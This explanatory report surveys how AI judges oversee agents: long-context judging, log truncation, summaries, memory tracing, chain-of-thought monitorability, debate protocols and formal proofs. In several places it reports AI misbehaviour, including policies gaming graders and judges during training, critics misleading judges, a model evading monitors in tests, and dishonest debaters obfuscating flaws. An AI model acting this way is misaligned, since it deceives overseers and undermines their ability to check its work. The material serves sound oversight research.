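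Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on the reasoning tasks at 128,000 tokens. Guessing would have scored higher, so the model was probably failing to give a usable verdict. Tang and colleagues found that, on long inputs, judges often ignored the required format or the text itself, or gave an explanation that contradicted their verdict.

Tang and colleagues then trained judges for long texts. To make each training example, they found the relevant passages, asked a strong model for a verdict on those passages alone, and padded the text back to full length. Training raised the average score of a judge based on Qwen3-8B from 31.3 to 43.9, compared with 40.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37.5 for guessing. Some of the labels treated as correct come from automatic measures such as word overlap with a reference answer, so mistakes in them may hold the scores down. The method assumes that a judge is more reliable with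 a few relevant passages than with the whole text. If that also holds for agent runs, shortening a run could improve a verdict, as long as the relevant passages can be identified.

*Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that judges' performance on long responses varied with the position of the error and the length of the response.

The strongest recent judges handle long records much better. The OSWorld-Pro runs average 55 steps, and the judge's input averages about 145,000 tokens per task. Each task consists of several subgoals, such as adding a chart to a spreadsheet. For every step, the judge decides which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. The table shows agreement with the human labels, where 100 is perfect.

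| What the judge decides | Second human | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal the step targets | 98.4 | 97.0 | 94.5 |
| Whether the subgoal is feasible | 91.6 | 61.9 | 67.5 |
| Whether the step makes progress | 94.1 | 74.7 | 69.5 |
| Whether the step completes the subgoal | 97.6 | 94.3 | 67.8 |

Over a whole run, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly determined whether the agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for a second human. It was much worse at recognising when a subgoal was impossible. At maximum reasoning, it called the subgoal infeasible in 5.1% of steps, while people did so in 15.3%. Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility and progress are more subjective, though on both, people agreed far more with one another than with the judge.

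GPT-5.6 Sol also graded 14 models as agents, including itself, and ranked four Claude models above itself. This is weak evidence against self-preference, although Wang and colleagues found it reassuring. A judge can rank itself fifth and still score its own runs too highly, and only human labels for those runs could show whether it did.

For each step of a run, Pisupati and colleagues gave their judge only what the agent had seen up to that point. People agreed with the best judge about where an error was in about 88% of cases, and in about 65% they also accepted its reasoning. Because people reviewed only the errors that judges had flagged, these figures do not measure how many errors the judges missed.

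This design gives the judge the same context the policy had at each step, so the judge can miss what the policy missed. By step 260 of the database run, the scaffold may have removed the contents of the configuration file from the agent's context. A judge with exactly that context would not know that the folder was public either, so it would need more context than the policy had to catch the mistake.

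### Judging from the final reply

The simplest way to shorten the record of a run is to show the judge only the user's request and the agent's final reply. In the example, the agent might truthfully reply that it has moved the database and saved a backup, without mentioning the folder.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured what this kind of judge misses, using a simulated customer-support desk. A fixed script handles each refund request correctly in six steps: it verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, refunds the money or passes the case to a person, and replies. Mohammadi made faulty runs by changing one thing in a correct run, such as skipping the eligibility check, and replaying it. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 runs with one fault each, 50 for each of six fault types. Four of these types leave the final reply unchanged.

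The judge was Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. From the request and reply alone, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in each of those four types. It could not have detected any of them, because the text it read was identical to that of the clean run, and it flagged the clean runs just as often. Some fault types scored higher than others only because they occurred more often in the kinds of case that the judge flagged even when the run was clean. For example, it flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds but none of the 50 clean cases in three scenarios where the agent correctly refused a refund.

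Mohammadi's remedy is to compare each faulty run with the clean run that it came from. *Paired discrimination* is

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

A perfect judge scores 1 on this measure, and a judge that flags everything or nothing scores 0. The judge that saw only the reply scored 0 on all four types. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller judge that saw every step, also scored poorly because it flagged all 100 clean runs as well as 99% of the faulty ones.

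When Qwen2.5-14B saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults of the four types and none of the 100 clean runs, so Δ was 1. But with only 100 clean runs, its actual false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of real runs were faulty, about 40% of the judge's alarms could then be false.

The same judge did badly when the fault was in the reply itself. In one type of fault, the reply contains an invented promise, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the run. The judge caught one of the four promises all 8 times, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. It often went through the steps, found them correct and passed the run. Overall, it caught 86% of the 300 faults.

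The judge's instructions also matter. When Mohammadi showed the judge every step but asked only about the reply, Δ on the four types fell from 1 to 0.69. The judge still caught every refund that was wrong or lacked an eligibility check, but missed most cases where the agent had used the wrong tool. A developer who gives a judge the full record should therefore also tell it to check the steps.

The testbed is very artificial. The runs are short, and each faulty one contains one fault from a fixed list. The reply to the customer also sometimes stays the same when a real agent's would change. For instance, the script refunds the wrong amount but still tells the customer the right one.

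Mohammadi also had Qwen2.5-14B handle 60 requests and then judge its own runs. An automatic checker found faults in 13 of the runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early.

| What the judge saw | Flagged, of 13 runs that failed the automatic check | Flagged, of 47 runs that passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | 11 | 18 |
| Every step | 6 | 4 |

Here, the judge with less information caught more of the faults but raised many more false alarms. When an agent stops early, its reply usually shows it, so a judge could detect the fault without seeing the steps. In all seven faulty runs that the better-informed judge missed, the final reply read as if the agent had dealt with the request. The sample is small, and the checker cannot detect two of the six fault types.

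These results do not show how often real agents make mistakes that leave no trace in the reply. But the score of 0 does not depend on the testbed or the model, because a judge cannot detect a fault that leaves its input unchanged, no matter how capable it is or how long it reasons.

### Cutting steps and tool output

A developer can instead keep part of the run. If the scaffold keeps a random sixth of the steps, the chance that both step 40 and step 260 survive is

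1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36 ≈ 3%

A fault that shows in a single step would still be visible in the record 17% of the time, but one that shows only when three steps are read together would be visible less than 0.5% of the time.

Choosing steps by position can work better. When a run is too long, *AMA-Bench* keeps equal amounts from the beginning and end and discards the middle. This helps if the fault is a mismatch between the user's request and the final result. In the database run, this method would keep steps 1 to 25 and 276 to 300 and lose both steps that matter.

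Another option is to remove tool output, which Lindenbauer and colleagues found makes up about 84% of an average turn in one coding scaffold. At that rate, removing all of it from the example would leave 96,000 tokens, just within the judge's limit. The judge could then read all of the agent's reasoning and actions. But it would miss the warning about the public folder, which appeared in tool output when the agent opened a file. It also couldn't check a claim that the tests had passed without the test results. An agent can often manage without old tool output because it has already acted on it, but a judge needs that output to tell whether the agent did so correctly.

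Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, describe a more selective method called LiteTrajEval, which Huawei uses on its own agents. It cuts every run to at most 50,000 characters and has one model call judge the result. The cutting works as follows:

1. Rules that a language model wrote from earlier runs mark each step's output as normal, a warning or an error.
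2. The system converts tables, logs and similar output to a more compact form, and replaces repeated text with a reference to where it first appeared.
3. If the record is still too long, the system shortens the longest outputs, starting with normal steps. Warnings and errors keep more of their text.
4. Within each shortened output, it keeps the passages that seem most relevant to the task and the step, and avoids near-duplicates.

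Every step stays in the record, at least in outline, so the judge can still follow the order of events.

Phan and colleagues tested the method on 73 failed runs, 44 from a general assistant and 29 from customer support. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, it reported a fault in 43 of the assistant runs and 26 of the support runs. In those runs, it came within three steps of 83% and 82% of the failures that people had marked. The figures for AgentRx, which makes several calls to the same model for each run, were 45% and 59%. The rules alone reported a fault in only 57% of the assistant runs and 31% of the support runs.

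One support run shows why the rules are not enough. A customer wanted to cancel a garden hose and keep the rest of an order. The agent offered to cancel only the hose, which the shop's system could not do, and two steps later cancelled the whole order. No tool reported an error, but the judge found the mistake by comparing the offer, the cancellation and what the customer wanted.

These results do not show how much is lost by cutting the records, because they compare the judge with a different system rather than with the same judge reading the full record. Support runs averaged only 35,870 characters, so many probably needed no cutting. All 73 runs had failed, so the test cannot measure false alarms, and a judge that flagged every run would have had a perfect detection rate.

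Both important steps in the database run would probably count as normal, so LiteTrajEval would shorten them before it shortened any warnings or errors. It would keep the warning in the configuration file only if that line seemed relevant to moving a database.

### Summaries of summaries

A developer can divide a run into chunks, have a model summarise each one, and judge the summaries, rather than discarding parts of the run. OpenAI used a similar approach for books in 2021. A model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had a summary of the whole book. People judged the higher-level summaries against the summaries below them, so they didn't have to read the book. This was an early practical answer to the problem in Leike and colleagues' fantasy novel example.

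An evaluator that compares each level of summary with the level below it cannot detect what is already missing from the lower level. If the summary of chapter 2 leaves out a clue that explains the ending, the summary of the book can be wrong even when every later summary is faithful to its sources.

For agent runs, *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), by the CodeArts Model Team, describes a method called STITCH. It first divides the run at safe points, for example after a tool has returned its result. A split between an action and its result could make a sensible action look pointless. A model then reads the chunks in order. For each chunk k, it receives a short summary of the run so far, mₖ₋₁, and produces scored descriptions of the subtasks in the chunk and an updated summary:

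(scoresₖ, mₖ) = judge(chunkₖ, mₖ₋₁)

A final stage combines the descriptions and scores into an assessment of the whole run. It does not see the original text.

With six chunks of 50 steps, step 40 of the database run is in the first chunk and step 260 is in the sixth, so the warning has to survive five summaries before the model reads about the backup. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping the warning, the chance that all five keep it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. At 70% each, it is 17%. The first summary may be the most likely to drop the warning, because at that point nothing suggests that the folder will matter. A second pass can help, in which the model rereads the early chunks with a list of the files, folders and accounts that the agent later used.

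STITCH was tested as a way to select training data. Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 26.6% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified before training, 34.4% after training on runs chosen by a standard method, and 43.4% after training on data chosen with STITCH. For models with more than 200 billion parameters, training on STITCH's selection raised the score by only about two percentage points. STITCH also applies a simple statistical filter before the chunk-by-chunk reading, so even the large gain can't be attributed to the summaries alone. Training can also benefit from data that is good on average even if STITCH misjudges many runs, so these gains are weak evidence that it judges any one run correctly.

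### Summaries by the policy and by someone else

An agent often summarises its own work so that it can continue after its context fills up. These summaries would be easy to pass to the judge, but they aren't written for evaluation. *MemPO* (2026) trains an agent to retain the information that contributes most to solving the task. *MEMENTO* (2026) trains an agent's note-taking with rewards for the final outcome of the whole run and for the format and validity of the notes. An agent trained in these ways learns to keep what helps it finish the task, so it may leave out a test it skipped or an instruction it misread, though both would be relevant to the judge's assessment.

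Summaries can lose important information even when the agent itself uses them. In Lindenbauer and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning solved 40.4% of issues with its full history, 36.4% when the scaffold removed old tool output, and 31.4% with summaries.

If the policy's reward depended on a judge that reads these summaries, training would favour summaries that make the work look good, much as GopherCite's training favoured quotes that raters found convincing. *MEMENTO* reports a related problem with answers: in early experiments, the agent often learned to exploit the model that graded it. *MEMENTO* therefore screened answers for signs such as hedging and excessive length, and used a different judge for the final evaluation.

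A developer can instruct an independent summariser to read the original record and report what the judge needs, such as failed tests, changes of plan and actions that the agent cannot undo. This requires a model to read the whole run again. If the summariser is a copy of the agent's model, it may leave out the same details that the agent would. The developer can test for this by checking whether the summary mentions faults already known to be in the run.

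The agent's summary is still useful as evidence of what the agent believed. Suppose the summary describes "archive" as a private folder. A judge with both the summary and the log can see that the agent misread or forgot the warning. With the summary alone, the judge would probably make the same mistake.

### Searching the full log

The last option is to keep the whole log and let the judge decide what to read. In the database run, the scaffold could give the judge an index with a 50-token description of each of the 300 steps. The index would take 15,000 tokens and leave room to read 42 steps in full. If the judge saw that the agent had saved customer data to "archive", it could search for that name and find the warning at step 40. Reading the step that saved the data and the step with the warning would take about 4,000 tokens.

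Searching the log works only if the judge knows what to search for. If the configuration file listed the public folder by a number instead of its name, a simple text search would miss it. A judge can reduce the risk by starting with the actions that could do the most harm and looking for every earlier step that is relevant to them. If it has access to the environment, it can also look outside the log, for example by checking the folder's current permissions.

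An ordinary program can scan every step before the judge starts. Mohammadi's checker applied eight rules to the whole run, such as requiring an eligibility check before a refund. It caught every fault of four types and none of the other two, with no false alarms on the 100 clean runs. An extra rule that required tools to be used in a fixed order caught one of the missed types. But on the 60 runs by a real agent, it flagged 27 of the 47 that the other rules had passed. Strict rules can therefore cover a whole log with little compute, but they may reject unusual ways of doing a task correctly.

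A full log can also show that something did not happen. If a program searches every command and finds no test run, the agent did not run the tests through any tool the scaffold records. If a summary doesn't mention tests, the evaluator can't tell from it whether the agent ran them.

Some logs are too large for people to read in full, even if they work on them full time. In August 2026, METR reviewed a case in which AI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One person spending 30 seconds on each would need almost 600 hours. Random sampling can reveal common behaviour in a log of this size. If one message in a thousand shows a problem, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one such message. But if the problem shows only when two particular messages are read together, a sample of the same size has about a 0.2% chance of including both. To find links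 like these, reviewers need to follow names, replies and files from one message to the next.

### Memory from earlier sessions

Even a complete log of one run can leave out information that the agent used. Many agents keep a memory between sessions, such as a file of notes about a user or a code base. Suppose a user told the agent last month not to change a certain folder, and today the agent works around that folder with an awkward fix. A judge that sees only today's session may reject the fix as needlessly complicated.

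Wrongly trusting an agent's earlier notes is more dangerous than wrongly doubting them. For example, an agent may ignore a failing test and cite its own note from an earlier session, which says that the test often fails for no reason. A judge that sees the note but not that session cannot tell whether the agent had run the test twenty times or had failed to fix a bug.

Giving the judge every earlier session would soon be impractical, since fifty sessions as long as the database run would come to 30 million tokens. Instead, the scaffold can save each memory with a link to the steps that led to it, and record which memories the policy reads in each session. The judge then needs to trace only the memories that affected the work. If the agent used the note about the unreliable test, the judge would open the old test results and check whether they support the note.

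The scaffold should also keep old versions of the memory. The policy may correct or delete a note after using it, and a judge that reads the current file would see a different memory from the one the policy acted on.

Judges may also struggle to assess how well a policy manages its memory. *MemoryRewardBench* (2026) gave reward models records of memory management and tested whether their verdicts changed when the order of the options was swapped. Most models became much less consistent once the records exceeded 32,000 tokens, and Llama-3.3-70B's performance fell sharply at 64,000. Tracing one memory to the few steps that produced it gives the judge a much shorter record.

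## Letting a cheaper judge rely on work it did not do

A judge with much less compute than the policy can still reach a sound verdict if someone else has done the heavy computation and left something that takes little compute to check. The policy can hand over its reasoning or supply a machine-checkable proof, or an opponent with the policy's resources can search for flaws and show them to the judge.

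### Reading the policy's reasoning

Suppose a policy writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning while it looks for the cause of a crash. It tests 25 possible causes, spending about 2,000 tokens on each, and the last one is right. A judge that had to find the cause alone might need to write just as much. If it has the policy's reasoning, it can go to the last 2,000 tokens and check one cause. Even reading all 50,000 tokens is usually faster than writing them, because a model writes tokens one at a time but can process existing text in parallel.

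The reasoning may also contain information missing from the output. For example, the fix may set a 30-second time limit, and the reasoning may show that the policy guessed this number after failing to find the documentation. The judge can then check that number first.

How much work the judge saves depends on what the policy writes down. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) propose measuring the *legibility* of the reasoning (whether a person can follow it) and its *coverage* (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). They had a language model score the reasoning of several leading models of the time on difficult benchmarks, and the models did well on both measures. With full coverage, a judge can follow the policy's reasoning to its answer without doing any search of its own.

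But high coverage does not show that the policy reached its answer through the reasoning it wrote down. Written reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the output. Faithfulness hardly matters for a mathematical proof, because a valid argument is valid whether or not the policy relied on it, but it matters much more when the judge has to determine why an agent deleted a file.

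OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has lower *monitorability* than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning its reasoning is less useful for detecting misbehaviour. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors in tests that pushed it to do so. The evidence comes largely from such tests, and OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. According to the model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, monitorability was lower "across most output token lengths".

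Future models may write down less of their reasoning, and a judge cannot save work by reading steps the policy never wrote down. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses *looped Transformers*, which can run the same layers several times before producing the next token. Several AI safety experts worried that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all.

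A cheaper judge should use the policy's reasoning mainly to find things to check. If the reasoning mentions a failed test, the judge can rerun it without trusting the policy. The judge learns much less from reasoning that mentions no problems.

### An opponent with the policy's resources

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two equally capable models argue before a weaker judge, one defending an answer and the other attacking it. This suits claims that have no short proof but can be refuted briefly if they are false, such as the claim that a code change is correct. The opponent searches for flaws, and the judge only has to decide whether a reported flaw is real, as DeepSeek's meta-verifier does.

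*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large pull request. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The pull request's author traces the function on that input, and the reviewer disputes one step, a library call. The author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up a version number.

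Each round narrows the dispute. If the opponent can always pick the half of a calculation that contains the mistake, 20 rounds reduce a million steps to one, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.

### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2018 proposal assumed debaters with unlimited computation. To win, an honest debater might have needed a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which honest debaters need far fewer steps.

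In the simplest version, the policy A writes out every step of its work, the opponent B names a step that it believes is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Write T for the number of steps in the work and l for the length of one question to a person. Up to constant factors, the limits are

| Participant | Computation |
|---|---|
| Honest debater | T log T |
| Dishonest debater | Unlimited |
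| Judge | l log T |
| People | A fixed number of judgements, however large T is |

An honest A wins if the answer is right and an honest B wins if it is wrong, whatever the other side does. The judge's work grows with log₂ T, where T is the number of steps in the work being judged. Going from a million steps to a billion raises log₂ T only from about 20 to 30, so the judge does about 50% more work.

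This version allows *cross-examination*, in which the judge and the debaters can question copies of either debater that have not seen the rest of the debate. A lying debater must then keep its story consistent across copies that cannot communicate.

People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover uncertain judgements. Suppose A reviews the research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out a study it considers flawed. A has to estimate how likely a person is to agree, say 75%. If B objects, the judge asks people about that one study, and A wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

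The number of judgements needed now depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small errors. If changing the probability of every human answer by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ, the protocol needs on the order of K² judgements. This saves work only if K grows more slowly than √T. The judge reaches the right verdict at least 60% of the time, and taking the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would raise this to about 98%.

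A fixed number of judgements can still be a very large one. With K = 1, the constants printed in the paper require

192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 20 million

samples of human judgement to settle one disputed step. These constants are probably far from the best possible, but the theorem promises only that the number does not grow with T.

The guarantee also depends on strong assumptions. People must be able to check A's whole argument step by step, given enough time, and the debaters must accurately predict how people would judge each step. The theorem's standard of correctness is human judgement, so it does not protect against mistakes that people make consistently.

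B also needs enough compute to check all the work. In debate, the judge needs little compute, but the opponent needs about as much as the policy used to do the work. After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would trust A's output without asking a person whenever B raises no objection. If B is a copy of the policy with a small fraction of its compute budget, the lack of an objection is weak evidence that the output is right.

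Another reason to use two debaters is that the main theorems about checking a single powerful prover do not hold in general when the task depends on outside judgements, such as a person's. But *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-prover protocols for computations of this kind, which would remove the need for an opponent where they apply.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Writing out a complete argument can take a lot of work. For a pull request, the author would have to document why every piece of the code is right. Giving an outline and expanding only the parts that the opponent disputes would take less work, but a dishonest debater could then put a flaw where nobody can find it, which is known as the *obfuscated-arguments problem*.

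Suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and debater A claims that x is prime. A fast test shows both debaters that the claim is false without revealing the factors. A divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of x. Debater B knows that at least one of these claims is false but would have to factor x to find out which.

Suppose A splits an argument into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. B has a 10% chance of picking the false one. If A then splits the false subclaim into ten more, B's chance of following the flaw through both rounds is 1%. A nearly always wins, even though both debaters know the argument is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such arguments arose without anyone planning them.

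In *prover-estimator debate*, B gives the probability that each subclaim is true instead of having to find the flaw. A must then choose a subclaim and say whether B's figure is too high or too low. If A has the direction right, A's reward is proportional to B's error. In the example, B can give each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. A will probably pick a true one, where B is off by only 10 percentage points. If A repeats the trick in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point, so A gains very little from hiding the flaw.

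The drawback is that the protocol rejects some correct arguments. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. For example, if two thirds of studies favour a drug, a quarter of the favourable ones would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If an argument has ten steps that must all be right, ρ is 10, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 10% chance of error in the conclusion.

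An honest A can be sure of winning only if it has a stable argument. The protocol rejects correct but unstable arguments because it has no way to distinguish them from obfuscated ones. A programmer can make the case for a code change more stable by supplying many overlapping tests, so that doubt about any one test matters little. Long mathematical proofs often lack this redundancy.

The expected reward that the theorem guarantees to an honest A can also be tiny. With d rounds of splitting, it is at least

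1 / ρᵈ⁺¹

With three rounds, this is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 for ρ = 10. Training would have to detect rewards this small among random variation.

Finally, B needs more compute than A. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the two budgets as comparable, but their bound on B's budget includes a factor of q × 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten. The protocol takes less work than writing out the full argument only when ρ is much smaller than q, so a developer would want a large q, but that also raises the bound on B's compute. The bound is a worst case, and a trained estimator might need much less.

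### Debates between real models

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as both debaters and four models as judges. In three of the sets, the debaters could quote from a source text that the judge could not open. On those sets, debate beat *direct answering*, in which the judge chooses an answer without help, for every judge except the weakest. But all the judges did best when they read the source themselves, so a developer who can give the judge the text should do that first.

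On text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly as a judge and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters, was less accurate with debate than without it.

Debate had a clearer advantage over *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent. When the model chose its own answer and was wrong, judges noticed much more often if an opponent argued against it. When the model was right, judges did somewhat worse with an opponent than without one.

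More recent experiments suggest that an opponent helps with some pairings of models but not others. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a critic read a stronger model's solution to a programming or logic problem and told a weaker judge whether it agreed. Compared with consultancy, adding the critic raised the judge's average F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and had no effect in the other two.

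In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the failures, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but in only 16–31% with one, and had started to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at judging solutions than at producing them, so this generation-verification gap alone did not make debate useful.

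This suggests that a critic with the judge's weights needs some other advantage, such as longer reasoning or a tool that the judge lacks. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) reports a small test of tool access on 100 school maths questions, in which some debaters had a calculator and the judge did not. Debate favoured true answers over false ones more than any other method tested, while consultancy did worse than letting the judge decide alone.

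People may use debates better than weaker models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known topics in science and technology. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

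These experiments all used debates to judge existing answers, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate to train a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve maths problems. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the solutions and decided the model's reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell after an early peak. When a copy of the model acted as the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model using the true answers.

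The copy was useful here because its training kept pace with the policy's, but it also had an incentive to mislead the judge. In early runs, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, whether or not it was right, and the researchers had to limit them to 150 words. They also describe a similar study by Wells and colleagues that limited the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens. The policy's accuracy rose in that study too, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

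Several of these studies also varied the amount of compute that went into a debate.

| Study | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Debaters chose the best of four arguments instead of writing one | No substantial gain in accuracy |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Three rounds instead of one | No significant effect |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | The judge reasoned before its verdict | No gain, or lower accuracy |
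| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | A second consultant instead of a critic | Did not close the gap to debate |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Rebuttals after the first critique | No measurable effect |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Panels of three to seven AI judges | No significant gain |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | An extra round during training | Made up for a weaker judge |

Most of the extra compute went to more arguments of the same kind, which helped little once the judge had received the main objection. For a single verdict, a developer can probably stop after one good critique. During training, a further round may be worth the extra compute, because the critic can mislead the judge and the policy needs a chance to reply. None of these comparisons gave the opponent a smaller reasoning budget than the policy, so they do not show how far a developer could cut the opponent's budget.

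A cheap judge may be good enough if the aim is only to rank models. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), six of seven judges of varying ability ranked four debaters in the same order, and only the weakest judge failed to separate them. A ranking like this can stay the same even when the judge gets many individual debates wrong.

### Proofs that a machine can check

A judge needs the least ability when the policy supplies a formal proof. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes the definitions, the statement and the proof as code, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules. The program needs no mathematical insight, and it accepts essentially no invalid proofs, no matter how many the policy submits.

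Ordinary written proofs are much harder to judge. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level maths problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that solutions to such problems are hard to verify without expert review.

In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had each been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reports that they came with a 249-page manuscript, Lean proofs and a "sorry" count of zero. In Lean, "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, so a count of zero means that no such gaps remain. Anyone with a computer can repeat the Lean check without understanding the mathematics.

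The check shows that the formal statement follows from the definitions, but not that it is the intended statement. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A statement can therefore look right to a mathematician but mean something slightly different. If a definition is so strict that nothing satisfies it, any claim about all the objects it describes is trivially true.

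In work on debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues used Lean to check their theorem about uncertain human judgements, but the protocol they checked differs from the one in the paper in its constants and its source of random numbers. They advise readers to trust the checked constants. Lean has therefore verified a protocol closely related to the printed one, and a person has to decide whether the differences matter.

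An early version of the prover-estimator paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability, and a version dated July 2026 corrects it. A formal check would probably have exposed the error, but it could not have shown whether either definition describes the arguments people make.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the mathematical arguments came from the AI system, and that OpenAI staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs and take responsibility for correctness. A reader who relies on the Lean proofs still has to compare each formal statement and its definitions with the original problem, which is usually much less work than reading the proof.

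A developer can make this comparison safer by having someone other than the policy write the formal statement before the policy starts. If the policy writes both the statement and the proof, it can choose a statement that is easier to prove, much as GopherCite could choose quotes that supported its answers. The developer can also test the definitions on familiar cases, for instance by proving that a known example satisfies them.

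Software leaves more room for this kind of mistake, because few programs come with a complete description of what they should do. A policy might prove that its new login function accepts a password only if it matches the stored one. The proof would still hold if the function also wrote every password to a public log, unless the specification forbade that.

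## What it costs to match or exceed the policy's compute

A developer who has no formal proof, no opponent and no useful record of the policy's reasoning has to spend compute on checking the policy's answers directly. A judge with the same compute budget as the policy costs about as much to run, and one that samples many critiques can cost many times more. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on the aim, because the best method for getting more correct answers can be poor at identifying wrong ones.

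### More solutions or more checks

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared two ways to spend a fixed budget on a problem. A model can write many solutions and take the most common answer, or it can write fewer, check each one several times and submit the one with the highest average score. If it writes S solutions and checks each V times, the cost is

C(S, V) = S(1 + λV)

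The unit of compute is the amount needed to generate one solution, and λ is the length of a verification relative to a solution. Majority voting uses no verifications (V = 0), so its total compute is S, the number of solutions.

For the models that Singhi and colleagues trained to verify, each check takes twice as much compute as a solution (λ = 2), so one solution with 32 checks uses as much compute as generating 65 solutions and taking a vote. Checking matched voting with a quarter as many solutions, but when the checks were included in the budget, Llama-3.1-8B needed 8 times as much compute to match voting on MATH, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%.

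| Model and test | Compute to match voting | Gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | Nearly double | 256× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

According to the paper's abstract, matching voting takes "up to 8×" as much compute, but with Qwen it took 64×. Checking helped most on hard problems, probably because the most common answer to a hard problem is more often wrong. The models are small or old. QwQ-32B, the only one trained to reason at length, reached its gain with the least extra compute.

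Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing compute budget, C, between writing solutions and checking them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. With 100 times the compute, the model should therefore write about 14 times as many solutions and run about 6 times as many checks on each. They generally advise increasing the number of solutions 1.5 to 2 times faster than the number of checks.

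### Better answers and better assurance

This advice is about getting right answers and doesn't settle how much to spend on oversight. Both methods always submit an answer, and the success rate measures only how often that answer is right. Two systems that are each right 80% of the time get the same score, even if one can flag most of its mistakes and the other can flag none. A developer deciding whether to rely on an output would much prefer the first system.

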